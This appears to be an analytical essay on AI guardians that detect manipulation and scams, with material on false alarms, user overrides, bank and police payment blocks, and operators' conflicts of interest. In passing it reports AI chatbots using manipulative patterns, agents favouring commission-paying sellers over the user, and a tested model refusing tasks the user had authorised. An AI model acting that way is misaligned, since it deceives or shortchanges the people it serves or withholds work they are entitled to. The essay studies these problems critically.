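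The guardian's precision in the experiment was 68%, since 8.73 of its 12.8 alarms were on messages scripted to be manipulative. But more than a third of all the messages were scripted that way. If only one message in a hundred were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, the precision would be 3.8%, with about 26 false alarms for each correct one. In an entirely honest chat of 28 messages, the guardian would raise about six false alarms.

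The script is an imperfect guide to which messages were manipulative. The two researchers who labelled a sample of messages each found manipulation in 88% of the scripted ones and 2% of the others. So some alarms on scripted messages were probably false, and a few on unscripted ones were probably correct. If those percentages hold for all the messages, the precision in the experiment was between 59% and 71%. If one message in a hundred were manipulative, precision would be below 5% even on the most favourable assumptions.

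Before the experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose the classifier from nine models by testing each on 90 messages, 30 of which were scripted to be manipulative. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 neutral messages, or 8%, so its false-alarm rate nearly tripled in the experiment. Part of the increase may come from choosing the best of nine models, since the top score on a small test is often partly luck. Participants may also have written things that the test conversations didn't include.

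The other eight models show how detection trades off against false alarms. One caught all 30 manipulative messages but flagged 54 of the 60 neutral ones. Another flagged only three neutral messages but missed half the manipulative ones.

Nobody knows how often manipulation occurs in ordinary chats, and one in a hundred may be too low for some kinds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a benchmark in which roughly half of conversations across 14 AI models showed manipulative patterns. Benchmark conversations may not resemble ordinary ones, but hollow flattery is surely far more common than an attempt to steal someone's savings. A guardian's alarms about flattery would therefore be correct more often than its alarms about theft, but each would prevent much less harm.

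### When a warden does more good than harm

In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment with people, the warden prevented 35.0 points of manipulation and cost 8.6 points of good outcomes in honest chats. If the share of chats that are manipulative is s and a successful manipulation is k times as bad as a spoiled honest chat, the warden helps when:

35.0 × k × s > 8.6 × (1 − s)

If both errors are equally bad, the share of manipulative chats, s, has to be above 8.6 ÷ 43.6, or about one in five, for the warden to do more good than harm. If a successful manipulation is ten times as bad as a spoiled honest chat, about one in forty is enough. In the simulations, the warden prevented less manipulation (22.3 points) and spoiled more honest chats (14.8 points), so manipulation would have to be more common.

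| Harm of a successful manipulation, compared with a spoiled honest chat | Share of manipulative chats needed, experiment with people | Share needed, simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The 8.6-point loss is also uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, the estimate compares roughly 120 honest chats with a warden to 120 without one, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. The true loss could be zero, and then the warden would help no matter how rare manipulation was. If the loss were 19 points and both errors were equally bad, about one chat in three would have to be manipulative for the warden to help overall.

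An average also hides differences between users. Someone who only asks a trusted assistant for recipes might be better off without the warden, while someone who negotiates with strangers' sales agents might want it on all the time. A guardian could therefore stay silent in low-risk settings, as Google's call detector ignores calls from contacts.

### The evidence needed for a note and for a block

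The break-even share helps someone decide whether to install a guardian. The guardian itself has to decide whether to intervene in a particular conversation. Let p be the probability that this interaction is manipulative, given everything the guardian has seen. Let B be the expected loss that an intervention would avert if it is, and C the cost of the intervention if it isn't. Intervening is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

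p > C ÷ (B + C)

B depends on both the money at stake and the chance that the intervention works. If a note has a 20% chance of stopping Ellen from sending her £8,000, B is £1,600. If a mistaken note costs a user £0.50 in time and worry, the guardian should send a note whenever p is above about one in 3,200.

Suppose the guardian can block the payment, and blocking would save the money 80% of the time. A mistaken block costs an honest user £400 on average. B is then £6,400, and the threshold is about one in 17, or 6%. If she might be buying a house and a block could cost her £5,000, the threshold rises to about 44%.

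Even a threshold of one in 17 is slightly too low for a guardian that could send a note instead. It should block only if the extra protection is worth the extra cost. Blocking averts £4,800 more than the note when the guardian is right and costs about £400 more when it is wrong, so the threshold is one in 13.

We can use the same rule to work out how much a false alarm can cost before a detector does more harm than good. According to Frontier Economics, the average scam payment has been £749 since the reimbursement requirement began. If we still assume that a note stops 20% of scams and a block stops 80%, a note averts an average loss of about £150 per scam and a block averts about £599.

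| False alarms per scam caught | Most that a mistaken note can cost | Most that a mistaken block can cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 165 | 91p | £3.60 |
| 5 | £30 | £120 |

With 165 false alarms per scam, a bank could justify sending every flagged customer a short note, but not making a long phone call to each. It could easily justify the call if there were only five false alarms per scam. This gives banks a reason to accept missing many scams in return for better precision.

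The rule works only if p is a real probability. The warden's risk grades can't serve as probabilities, since its medium-risk notes were more common with honest advisers. A developer would have to check that, among conversations the guardian scores at 10%, about one in ten is manipulative.

The developer would also have to adjust for the base rate. If half of the test conversations are manipulative, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is manipulative. If only one conversation in a hundred is manipulative in ordinary use, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or about 8%. That would be enough to justify sending Ellen a note, but hardly enough to justify a block.

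### Warnings that people stop heeding

A false alarm wastes a little of the user's time or money, and it may also make her less likely to heed the next warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues reviewed research on browser and security warnings, most of it from before AI chatbots were common. They report that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them, though changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. They also cite a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

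These findings create a dilemma for AI Watchdog. Its dog barks the same way each time so that users learn what the bark means, but a warning that always looks the same is easier to tune out. The text with each bark did vary, because a model wrote it in response to the conversation. But participants spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the whole study, so it can't show whether they would still have read that text after a month.

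Suppose each false alarm made Ellen 2% less likely to heed later warnings. If one message in a hundred were manipulative, AI Watchdog would raise 26 false alarms for each correct one, and after those 26 she would be about 40% less likely to heed the next warning. If she had a one in ten chance of ever facing a call like this one, each false alarm would reduce the expected value of a later £1,600 warning by £3.20. Adding that to the 50p cost of a mistaken note raises the threshold for a note from one in 3,200 to about one in 430.

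The frequency of alarms matters as well as the share that are correct. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so 5.2 million wrongly stopped payments a month would be about one per adult per year. That might annoy people, but it would be too rare for them to get used to. Someone who had a 28-message chat every day would hear AI Watchdog's dog bark at more than 2,000 honest messages a year. So a bank's payment warnings could have lower precision than a chat guardian's and still wear out people's attention less.

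Banks may run out of staff time to handle alerts before customers start ignoring them. Some payment firms told Frontier Economics that it can take them several calls, sometimes lasting hours, to persuade a victim. One firm said prevention of scams involving a single small payment was "almost non-existent", because alerts on such payments could overwhelm its staff.

More alarms can be useful, though. Another firm roughly tripled the alerts it sent to its investigators each week, and the value of the fraud it prevented also nearly tripled. The extra alerts seem to have been almost as useful as the earlier ones, at least by value.

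### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm can harm people who never chose to have a guardian. If Ellen's guardian wrongly tells her that an honest builder is manipulating her, he loses a job and may never find out why. A guardian that counts only the harm to Ellen will set C, the harm it assigns to a false alarm, too low and warn her too readily about people like him.

Payment firms' controls have already affected honest sellers. One company told Frontier Economics that some warnings to people paying legitimate merchants were "scaremongering". It also reported that the share of customers completing open banking payments fell by around ten percentage points after one payment firm required a card reader for first payments to a merchant. The company has an interest in easier payments, but its example shows how a check on the buyer can lose the seller a sale. Businesses also make payments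 themselves, and one firm worried that holding those payments would stop businesses from paying their staff.

The checks also burden the people they are meant to protect. One payment firm said it focused on older customers with large balances and people who were less comfortable with technology. This improves precision if scams are more common among those customers, but it also means they face more questions about honest payments. A consumer organisation described a victim who could hardly leave home and depended on online banking, so an account freeze was especially hard on her.

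A guardian that judges language could also be unfair to people because of how they speak. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who tested only in English, point out that what sounds like manipulative flattery in American English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of particular demographic groups or value systems. Neither team measured how often this happens.

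An overall false-alarm rate could easily hide a higher rate for some groups of speakers. Suppose a call detector wrongly flags 3% of honest callers who have an unusual way of speaking and 1% of other honest callers. If the first group makes up one caller in twenty, the overall rate is only 1.1%, but honest callers in that group are three times as likely as the others to have someone hang up on them. Makers would need to publish false-alarm rates for different groups of speakers, and testers would need enough honest calls from each group to measure them.

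Even overall false-alarm rates are mostly unavailable. Payment firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on false alarms or on how many legitimate payments they had delayed.

### Starting with a question

A guardian can reduce the burden of false alarms by starting with a mild intervention and using a stronger one only if the evidence gets worse. Suppose the detector with 1% false alarms flags 5.2 million honest payments and 31,500 scams each month, and the bank asks a short question about each one. If the bank uses the answers to clear 95% of the honest payments but only 20% of the scams, about 261,000 honest payments and 25,200 scams remain. The ratio falls from 165 honest payments per scam to about 10, so bank staff can call a much larger share of the customers whose payments are still flagged.

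Millions of honest customers still have to answer the question, and it lowers the share of scams caught from 90% to 72%. If criminals had coached half of the victims to give convincing answers, the share would be 45%, and staff would have to deal with 17 honest payments for every scam. Staff would miss victims such as Ellen, who had a story about a kitchen.

The second check also has to use different evidence from the first. A payment to a new builder might look suspicious because the account is new and the amount is large, and a follow-up check based on the same two facts would flag it again. Asking Ellen when the builder came to measure would add new evidence. So would calling her bank, which could confirm that it hadn't phoned her, whatever story she had ready.

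## What happens when the user insists

Suppose Ellen's guardian has called her bank, which confirms that it didn't ring her. The guardian tells her this, and also that the "safe account" belongs to a J. Marsh. Ellen still wants to pay. She says her caller warned her that she would hear both things, explaining that the thief in the branch answers the phones there.

The user should be able to override a false alarm. But a user who has been successfully manipulated also sincerely wants to go ahead. If she insists on transferring her savings, the guardian can't both respect her choice and protect her money.

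Some victims insist for weeks. In the case described by Leggatt (2023) in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, criminals posing as fraud investigators persuaded a British couple, Fiona and Robin Philipp, to move money into "safe accounts". A police officer visited to warn them in March 2018, but they refused to cooperate with her. The criminals had even made a call appear to come from the officer's mobile. Over the next eight days, Mrs Philipp went to her branch twice and sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, confirming each payment when Barclays phoned her. The police then alerted the bank, which froze her account and stopped a third payment of £250,000. The couple rang the fraud department and invented an urgent contract to get the block lifted. They accepted the truth only after the officer's third visit, three weeks after her first.

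When a user overrides a warning, that is only weak evidence that the alarm was false, because deceived users often insist too. Suppose 90% of customers making legitimate payments insist after a warning, compared with 60% of those being scammed. A guardian that thought a payment was 50% likely to be a scam should lower its estimate to 40% when the customer insists. If the manipulator prepares victims so well that 85% of them insist, the guardian should lower its estimate only to about 49%.

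### The argument for a final say

One premise is that adults may do what they like with their own money, even if it is unwise. If Ellen wanted to put £8,000 into her brother's failing café, the AI guardian on her phone should not stop her.

The reply is that she would be choosing the risk of the café, whereas she does not want to give J. Marsh £8,000. She is trying to keep her savings safe, so a guardian that stopped the payment would be helping her do that.

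This reply is weaker when the victim wants something besides money. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Singapore minister Sun (2025) describes a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her. She did want to help him, but the man he claimed to be didn't exist.

Another premise is that the guardian will often be wrong, and Ellen may know things that it doesn't. This is a reason to require strong evidence, such as her bank's denial that it called her, before a block, but it doesn't rule out blocks.

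The last premise is that someone could abuse a guardian's power to overrule its user. A controlling partner who set up Ellen's guardian, or an attacker who took it over, could use it to cut her off from her money. Time limits and a right of appeal reduce this danger, but only if the guardian's operator can't quietly remove them.

### The argument for stopping her

The opposing argument starts from the premise that Ellen would not pay if the caller hadn't lied to her. This is plainly true of a "safe account" scam. It's harder to establish when a companion chatbot has spent months encouraging a user's existing doubts about her sister, because she might have stopped seeing her sister anyway.

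The argument for overruling the user needs the premise that a choice produced by deception deserves less respect than other choices. People already accept this in cases of fraud, since nobody thinks a fraudster may keep the money because the victim sent it willingly. The objection is that the premise could justify far too much. Many people have false beliefs, for example about vitamins, that someone else gave them for profit, and few would want a guardian to overrule every purchase that followed. The premise is more acceptable if it covers only serious losses that the user can't easily reverse.

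The argument also assumes that a mistaken block does less harm than a completed scam. A customer can usually make a blocked payment later, whereas banks recover little of the money lost to scams. But someone can lose a house over a late payment. A block also may not stop a determined victim. Ellen could withdraw cash or use another bank. Sun describes a 33-year-old man who had lost S$200,000 to a woman he met online and then tried to borrow from his parents to "invest" more. A block can also make the caller more believable if he predicted that the bank would obstruct Ellen.

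The argument for stopping the user seems strongest in Ellen's case, because her reason for paying depends on a claim that her bank has contradicted. It seems weaker for the woman with the oil-rig fiancé, although she lost far more, and weaker still for the chatbot user. Lawmakers and courts have had to choose between these arguments and have disagreed.

### A bank's duty to carry out the instruction

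Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected her argument in 2023. Lord Leggatt wrote that when an account has enough money in it, the bank's basic duty is to carry out the customer's clear instruction promptly, and that whether the payment is wise is not the bank's concern.

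Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on earlier cases in which a company director told a bank to pay out the company's money for his own benefit. In those cases, a bank with reasonable grounds for suspicion had to check before paying. Leggatt explains that a company doesn't authorise its director to cheat it, so the bank needs to find out whether the instruction is really the company's. Mrs Philipp had given the instruction herself, so the bank had no need to check whether it was really hers.

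Her lawyers also argued that she never truly intended to pay criminals. Leggatt replied that a mistaken belief doesn't make an intention less real, even if someone else's lie caused the mistake. Fraud gives the victim a claim against the fraudster, but it doesn't cancel her instruction to a bank that had no part in the lie.

The judgment has several limits. A bank can't be obliged to break the law, and it may have to make inquiries if it has reason to think a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money. If the police give it reliable information that the customer doesn't have, it may be right to hold the payment, tell her and ask whether she still wants to go ahead. Leggatt left the exact test open. Until the police alerted it, Barclays knew nothing relevant about the payments that Mrs Philipp didn't know.

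Contracts can change the default rule. Barclays' terms allowed it to refuse a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, but did not require it to, so it could lawfully refuse the third payment. Without that term, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue the bank if its refusal had cost her money.

The ruling doesn't settle what a guardian should do, because the court was interpreting a contract and left the question of who should bear such losses to Parliament and regulators. A bank agrees to make payments, whereas Ellen would have installed a guardian to protect her from manipulation. The guardian's terms could specify what happens when she insists.

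The reasoning also suggests that the case is easier when a manipulator deceives an AI agent that pays bills for Ellen. The guardian can hold the payment and ask her, and this doesn't overrule her because she hasn't made the choice yet. However, the judgment doesn't consider AI agents, and a court might treat a tricked agent differently from a dishonest director.

### Refusing to repay people who ignored warnings

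Under Britain's reimbursement requirement, Ellen can override a warning but may have to bear the loss. Customers must meet a "consumer standard of caution", which includes paying attention to relevant warnings, reporting a suspected scam promptly and answering the firm's questions about it. A firm can refuse to repay a customer who fell short of this standard through gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness.

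Firms rarely refuse a refund because the customer wasn't cautious enough. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), they rejected 3% of claims for this reason in the first 18 months, and about 1,700 claims, or 2%, in the first quarter of 2026. These figures include people who were careless about the claim itself, so fewer than 3% of claims were rejected because the customer ignored a warning.

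Firms apply the standard differently. Frontier Economics found that one had rejected over 25% of cases for lack of caution, while others had rejected none. Firms said the standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. The share of claims in which they judged the customer to be vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%, and vulnerability can prevent a firm from applying the standard. Ellen's chance of getting her £8,000 back after an override could therefore depend on where she banks.

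The threat of losing a refund probably deters few victims. Ellen thinks she is rescuing her savings, so she doesn't expect to need a refund. The standard mainly affects who bears the loss after an override.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore allows the police to stop a scam victim from sending money when the victim refuses to believe them. When Sun introduced the bill that gave the police this power, she said that victims had sent the money themselves in 86% of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024. At the time, the police and banks had no legal power to stop someone who kept paying.

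The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out how the law works. An officer may order banks to restrict a person's accounts on two conditions:

- The officer reasonably believes that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one, or borrow money to benefit one.
- The order is necessary to protect the person, and other attempts to convince them have failed.

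The order normally goes to Singapore's seven major retail banks. It stops transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, but the person can apply to the police for access to money for living expenses and bills. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for up to 180 days in total. The person, or anyone who shares an account with them, can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final.

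Sun (2025) said at the end of the debate that an appeal could include proof that the other party is legitimate. Hazel Poa, an MP, had suggested letting people opt out of the whole system. Sun replied that orders were temporary and a last resort, and that after the maximum period "the responsibility must lie with the individual". An opt-out would respect people who dislike police control more than they fear fraud. But a scammer could tell a victim to opt out, so the opt-out would need a long waiting period before it took effect.

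The police have used the power less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, but the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 18 in the first year. Singapore had 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026. Orders may be rare because officers usually persuade people, or because they don't find out about many victims in time.

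*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026), a reply to parliament by the home affairs minister, gives some information on the first 12 orders. By mid-February 2026, the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the full 180 days, and nine were still in force. The police had approved withdrawals for daily expenses for ten of the 12 people. Shanmugam doesn't say whether the two people whose orders ran out later paid the scammers, or how much money the orders saved. At least some people seem to remain at risk after six months of attempts to convince them.

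Restriction orders also affect other people. Sun wanted to exempt joint accounts that require every holder's approval, since scammers are less likely to empty them, but the banks said this would be difficult. They also couldn't exempt automatic bill payments without major changes to their systems. Shanmugam says the government has decided not to prioritise more selective restrictions for now.

Critics of such powers worry that they will expand. In September 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026) proposed adding new police orders to the same Act. One kind could restrict a person's access to services for up to three years if the police suspect that the person will use them to help commit scams. These orders target suspected offenders, so they don't show that the power over victims has grown. But Fadli Fawzi (2026), an opposition politician,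 pointed out in a speech on the bill that the police also have an older power to freeze accounts, with no maximum period or automatic review. The 180-day limit therefore protects people only if the police use the newer power.

### A wait or a second person

A guardian could do more than advise Ellen without refusing her payment. The mildest option is to delay the payment and then let her make it if she still wants to. British banks can already hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a rule that major retail banks in Singapore introduced in October 2025 for accounts with at least S$50,000. If more than half the balance would leave within 24 hours, the bank blocks the transfer or holds it for 24 hours. Ellen's savings are too small to trigger this rule. No published results show how many people changed their minds during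 the wait.

The Philipps' case suggests that a one-day delay is often too short. They didn't accept that they were victims until ten days after Barclays froze the account. Time alone probably didn't convince them, since they'd had eleven days to reflect on the officer's first warning before the freeze. A delay seems more useful if someone the victim trusts talks to them during it.

The guardian could therefore contact a person Ellen chose in advance. In 2026, the board that runs CPF, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme, introduced a service that copies notifications about important transactions to up to two trusted contacts. The contacts can't stop a transaction, and the Singapore Police Force gives no figures on how many people have signed up or how much money the service has saved. The best evidence for trusted contacts is the fall in elder exploitation after US states let financial firms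 call them, though those firms could also delay payments.

A contact who could stop a payment would protect Ellen more, but she would have to trust that person a great deal. In Sun's milder example, a victim agrees to let a sibling monitor his transactions through a joint account and advise him. The police might then decide that they don't need a restriction order.

The user's choice of contact matters. Mrs Philipp might well have named her husband, but the criminals had contacted him first, and he lied to the bank cashier on their instructions. A contact who lives elsewhere and isn't on the user's phone calls is less likely to fall for the same story.

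### Limits the user sets in advance

Before anyone tries to manipulate her, Ellen could also decide how much protection she wants. For example, she could tell her guardian never to let her move more than £1,000 while she is on the phone to someone she doesn't know. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If Ellen later insists on making such a payment, the guardian follows the instruction she gave while calm.

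This answers much of the objection about autonomy, but not all. Ellen may have a good reason to change her mind, because when she set the limit she didn't know what she would need the money for. She must be able to remove the limit, but if she can remove it immediately, her caller can tell her to remove it.

Singapore's banks offer a popular limit of this kind, called Money Lock. Customers choose an amount of their savings that nobody can transfer digitally. According to the Singapore Police Force, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion by the end of June 2026, an average of about S$83,000 each. The total was S$5.4 billion in February 2024. Many people are evidently willing to accept some inconvenience for protection, at least for savings they don't expect to need soon.

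Evidence that the lock prevents scams is much weaker. Caproasia cites an official statement from early 2024 that there had been no reports of phishing or malware scams involving locked funds, but the scheme was then only a few months old. The statement also doesn't cover cases where a scammer persuades users to unlock the money themselves, since phishing and malware scams typically involve a criminal stealing login details or taking over a device.

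A persuaded customer can unlock their savings quite easily. The Singaporean bank UOB doesn't let customers reduce the locked amount online or by phone, but they can unlock it instantly at any of its cash machines in Singapore. Having to use a machine would stop a thief who had Ellen's password. It would also force Ellen to leave the house, which might give her time to think. But the Singapore Police Force reports that scammers already get victims to deposit cash at machines and to hand over cash or gold in person, so many victims would probably go to a machine to unlock their savings too.

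A savings lock would protect Ellen better if she could add protection immediately but had to wait two days to remove it. The delay would make it harder for a caller to rush her, and she could still get her money if she planned ahead. Singapore's major retail banks already use similar cooling periods when a customer raises a transaction limit or changes contact details.

Some limits work before the manipulation starts. More than 1.3 million phone subscribers in Singapore have chosen to block calls from overseas. A user could tell her guardian to refuse sales agents or to end any call that mentions a "safe account". She wouldn't have to argue with the callers it blocked, but she would also miss some honest calls.

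### A scam and an honest deadline

Suppose Ellen now has to make a legitimate payment that looks very similar. She is buying a flat, and her solicitor's office rings at noon to say an £8,000 deposit must arrive by five o'clock or the seller will choose another buyer. She has never paid this account before, the amount is most of her savings, and the caller is telling her to hurry. The guardian flags the payment as a possible scam, but Ellen insists on making it.

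| Design | "Safe account" scam | Deposit due by five o'clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | Ellen overrides the warning and sends the money | She pays on time |
| 24-hour hold | The caller must keep her convinced overnight | She misses the deadline |
| Message to her son | He may ring her in time, but she can still pay | He may already know about the flat, and she pays on time |
| Her son's approval | He can refuse unless the caller has deceived him too | She pays on time only if he answers |
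| Lock she can open at a cash machine | The caller sends her to the machine | She goes to the machine and pays on time |
| Lock that takes two days to open | The caller must keep her convinced for two days | She pays on time only if she unlocked the money earlier |
| Restriction order | The banks stop the payment while the police talk to her | Police checks should prevent an order, but a mistaken one would make her miss the deadline |

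If a hold made Ellen lose the flat, it could do her more harm than the scam, because her bank would probably have to repay most of the £8,000.

The two-day lock is better for an honest Ellen than a hold of the same length, because she knows about it in advance and could unlock the deposit when she starts looking at flats. Advance knowledge doesn't help in an emergency she couldn't foresee, so she shouldn't lock all her savings.

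Holds on payments would cause less trouble if independent evidence could end them early. If Ellen were sending a deposit to her solicitor, the guardian could look up the solicitor's public number, confirm the account details and release the money within minutes. If the request came from a scammer posing as her bank, the bank would say it hadn't called, and the hold would continue. Ellen's insistence wouldn't shorten the hold in either case, but she could give the guardian something to check.

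Early release would also let a guardian act on weaker evidence. Suppose a hold would save Ellen an average of £3,200 if the payment is a scam and cost £100 if it is honest. Under the rule for deciding when to intervene, the guardian should hold the payment if the chance of a scam is above about 3%. If a quick check released nine in ten honest payments at no cost, the average cost of holding an honest payment would fall to £10 and the threshold to about 0.3%.

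A phone call can't settle every case. Her family and the police had already told the woman with the oil-rig fiancé that he was a fraud, but she kept sending money. A guardian could hold her next payment for two days, but she would probably still want to make it afterward. According to Sun, it took repeated conversations with the police to convince her. A guardian would need to arrange conversations like that during the hold, ideally with someone she already trusted.

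## Whom the guardian works for

A guardian that can hold a payment, or choose who talks to Ellen while she waits, has a good deal of power over her, and its operator may have its own reasons for using that power.

Suppose she wants to move her £8,000 from an account that pays 1% interest to one at another bank that pays 4.5%. A guardian might well flag this because it is a large first payment to a new account. If she heeds the warning and leaves the money where it is, she loses £280 a year in interest and her bank keeps a cheap deposit. If the bank runs the guardian, it has less reason to fix this false alarm than one that annoys a customer paying her builder, even if nobody there intends to keep her deposit this way.

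### Four possible operators

| Operator | Main income | Cost to it of a miss | Cost to it of a false alarm | What it would rather not flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | Deposits, loans and fees | Often a refund to the victim | Staff time and complaints | Its own poor-value products |
| Phone or platform company | Devices, advertising and a share of sales | Some reputation | Users switch the guardian off, and advertisers complain | Its advertisers and sellers |
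| Maker of the user's AI assistant | Subscriptions, advertising and perhaps commissions | Some reputation | Users drop the assistant | Its own assistant and its partners' offers |
| Independent body | Subscriptions, donations or grants | Much of its reputation | Reputation, and legal threats from firms it accuses | Its funders |

Of the four, only the bank regularly loses money when it misses a scam, because British banks have to repay most victims of payment scams. The requirement doesn't apply if Ellen sends money abroad or a companion chatbot turns her against her sister, so it gives the bank no incentive to prevent either.

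A phone company can monitor a scam call as it happens. But most British payment scams start on online platforms, so a guardian run by a platform would often have to warn people about the platform's own adverts and listings. Similarly, if the maker of Ellen's AI assistant also ran her guardian, it would have to warn her about its own product whenever the assistant flattered her or favoured a partner's hotel.

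An independent body has the fewest conflicts of this kind, which is why Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept AI Watchdog separate from the chatbot it monitored. But an independent body depends on the other three for access. The phone maker decides whether an outside app can listen to calls, and the bank decides whether the app can see payments.

### How the makers of personal agents earn money

Some people already have an AI agent that shops for them. Meta (2026) launched one, Muse, in the United States in September. It browses the web, fills in forms, negotiates and buys things, but checks with the user before sending an email or paying. OpenAI offers rival agents called Dots.

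Most people will probably use Muse for free. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said the free version should be enough for the vast majority, and that the $20 and $100 monthly plans help cover computing costs. Muse has no advertising, but Meta is exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in more revenue, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention commissions.

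A commission would be harder to notice than an advert. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys the $450 one because its maker has a deal with that seller. If the deal were a 5% commission, the maker would earn $22.50 and the user would pay $25 more than necessary. The user might still be pleased with the price, having expected to pay up to $500.

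Meta promises that Muse doesn't share users' conversations or the data on their virtual machines with its ad systems. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reports that this is stricter than Meta's general privacy policy, which lets the company use the data people share to train AI and target ads. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's earlier assistant, Meta AI, would eventually make money from ads or subscriptions. By that October, Meta had taken a first large step towards using chats with Meta AI in its ad business, according to Fortune (2025). Muse's users have a better promise than Meta AI's users had, but Muse is free and has high computing costs, which will put pressure on Meta to weaken it. The promise covers only advertising, so Meta may still train its models on what people ask Muse unless they opt out.

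OpenAI shows ads to people who use ChatGPT without paying, but not to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, and labels them as sponsored. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that people who decline personalised ads still get ones that match the current topic. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but that leaves open whether the company earns anything when a Dot buys something.

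By default, ChatGPT can't see the ads that appear with its answers, according to an OpenAI help page. This helps keep advertisers from influencing the answers, but it also means ChatGPT can't warn Ellen about an ad for a "guaranteed" investment unless she shares the ad with it.

Muse has its own monitor, Sentinel, which runs separately on the same virtual machine. Sentinel checks each of Muse's actions before it reaches the internet, and can allow it, block it or ask the user. This might stop a scammer's website from tricking Muse into sending out Ellen's personal details. But Meta makes both Muse and Sentinel. If Meta took a commission from a furniture shop, Sentinel would have no obvious reason to block a purchase there, because Muse would be working as Meta intended.

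### What a duty of loyalty would require

Lawyers, doctors and trustees owe the people they serve legal duties of loyalty and care, called fiduciary duties. Loyalty means putting the other person's interests above one's own, and care means being well informed before acting. The law imposes these duties where one person has power over another's affairs and no contract could cover everything that might happen, as Benthall and Shekman explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

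A guardian fits this description, since Ellen can't list in advance every trick it should catch and can't easily see what it has ignored. A duty of loyalty would forbid the operator from making the guardian more lenient toward the operator's own products. A duty of care might require the operator to measure misses and false alarms before releasing the guardian.

Benthall and Shekman set out six steps for designing or auditing such a system:

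1. Establish the context it works in, with its roles and rules.
2. Identify its principals, the people it must serve.
3. Assess their interests.
4. Decide how to combine those interests if they conflict.
5. Check that the system is loyal to them.
6. Check that its makers have taken enough care.

Nobody can check a guardian's loyalty without first deciding whom it serves, which could be Ellen or the son who pays for it. A principal's consent to the terms doesn't excuse the operator. If Ellen clicked "accept" on a clause that let the guardian ignore manipulation by the operator's partners, the operator would still have failed in its duty to her.

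Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain and puts the user first. They doubt that revealing conflicts is enough, because companies would put the information in terms that nobody reads or, if the law forbade that, show it so often that people would dismiss it. The experiment with books, in which "Sponsored" labels changed few people's choices, gives this view some support.

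They would rather change how the maker gets paid, so that its income depends on people using the assistant and not on what the assistant does. A subscription meets this condition, as does including the assistant in the price of a phone, but a commission on purchases doesn't. Even a subscription gives a guardian's operator a slight incentive to let it raise alarms, because a guardian that stays silent for a year can look like a waste of money.

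*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no duty of loyalty in any of them. The terms mostly leave the user with the risk of relying on the answers, and paying for a better plan generally doesn't change this.

Greenwood wrote the report for Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford University and the American organisation Consumer Reports. The project grew out of a workshop in April 2025 and is building prototype agents that act for consumers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* warns that companies can optimise agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives. Greenwood proposes that companies selling agents commit to specific behaviour in their contracts, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without telling the user. Anyone can then test whether the agent behaves that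 way.

Greenwood tried this on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, with a contract that listed its duties. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the model, and it passed all three. An agent that sided with the seller half the time would pass all three one time in eight. An AI judge approved the model's overall response in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios. He highlights one kind of failure, in which the model refused tasks that the user had authorised.

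### Objections and replies

Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty to serve Ellen's "best interests" could be too vague to enforce. They suggest separating clear disloyalty, such as a worse recommendation that earns the maker a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are unclear. Rules against clear disloyalty would cover much of what a guardian needs. The guardian can tell Ellen that a hotel pays the booking agent's maker even if it doesn't know which hotel is best for her.

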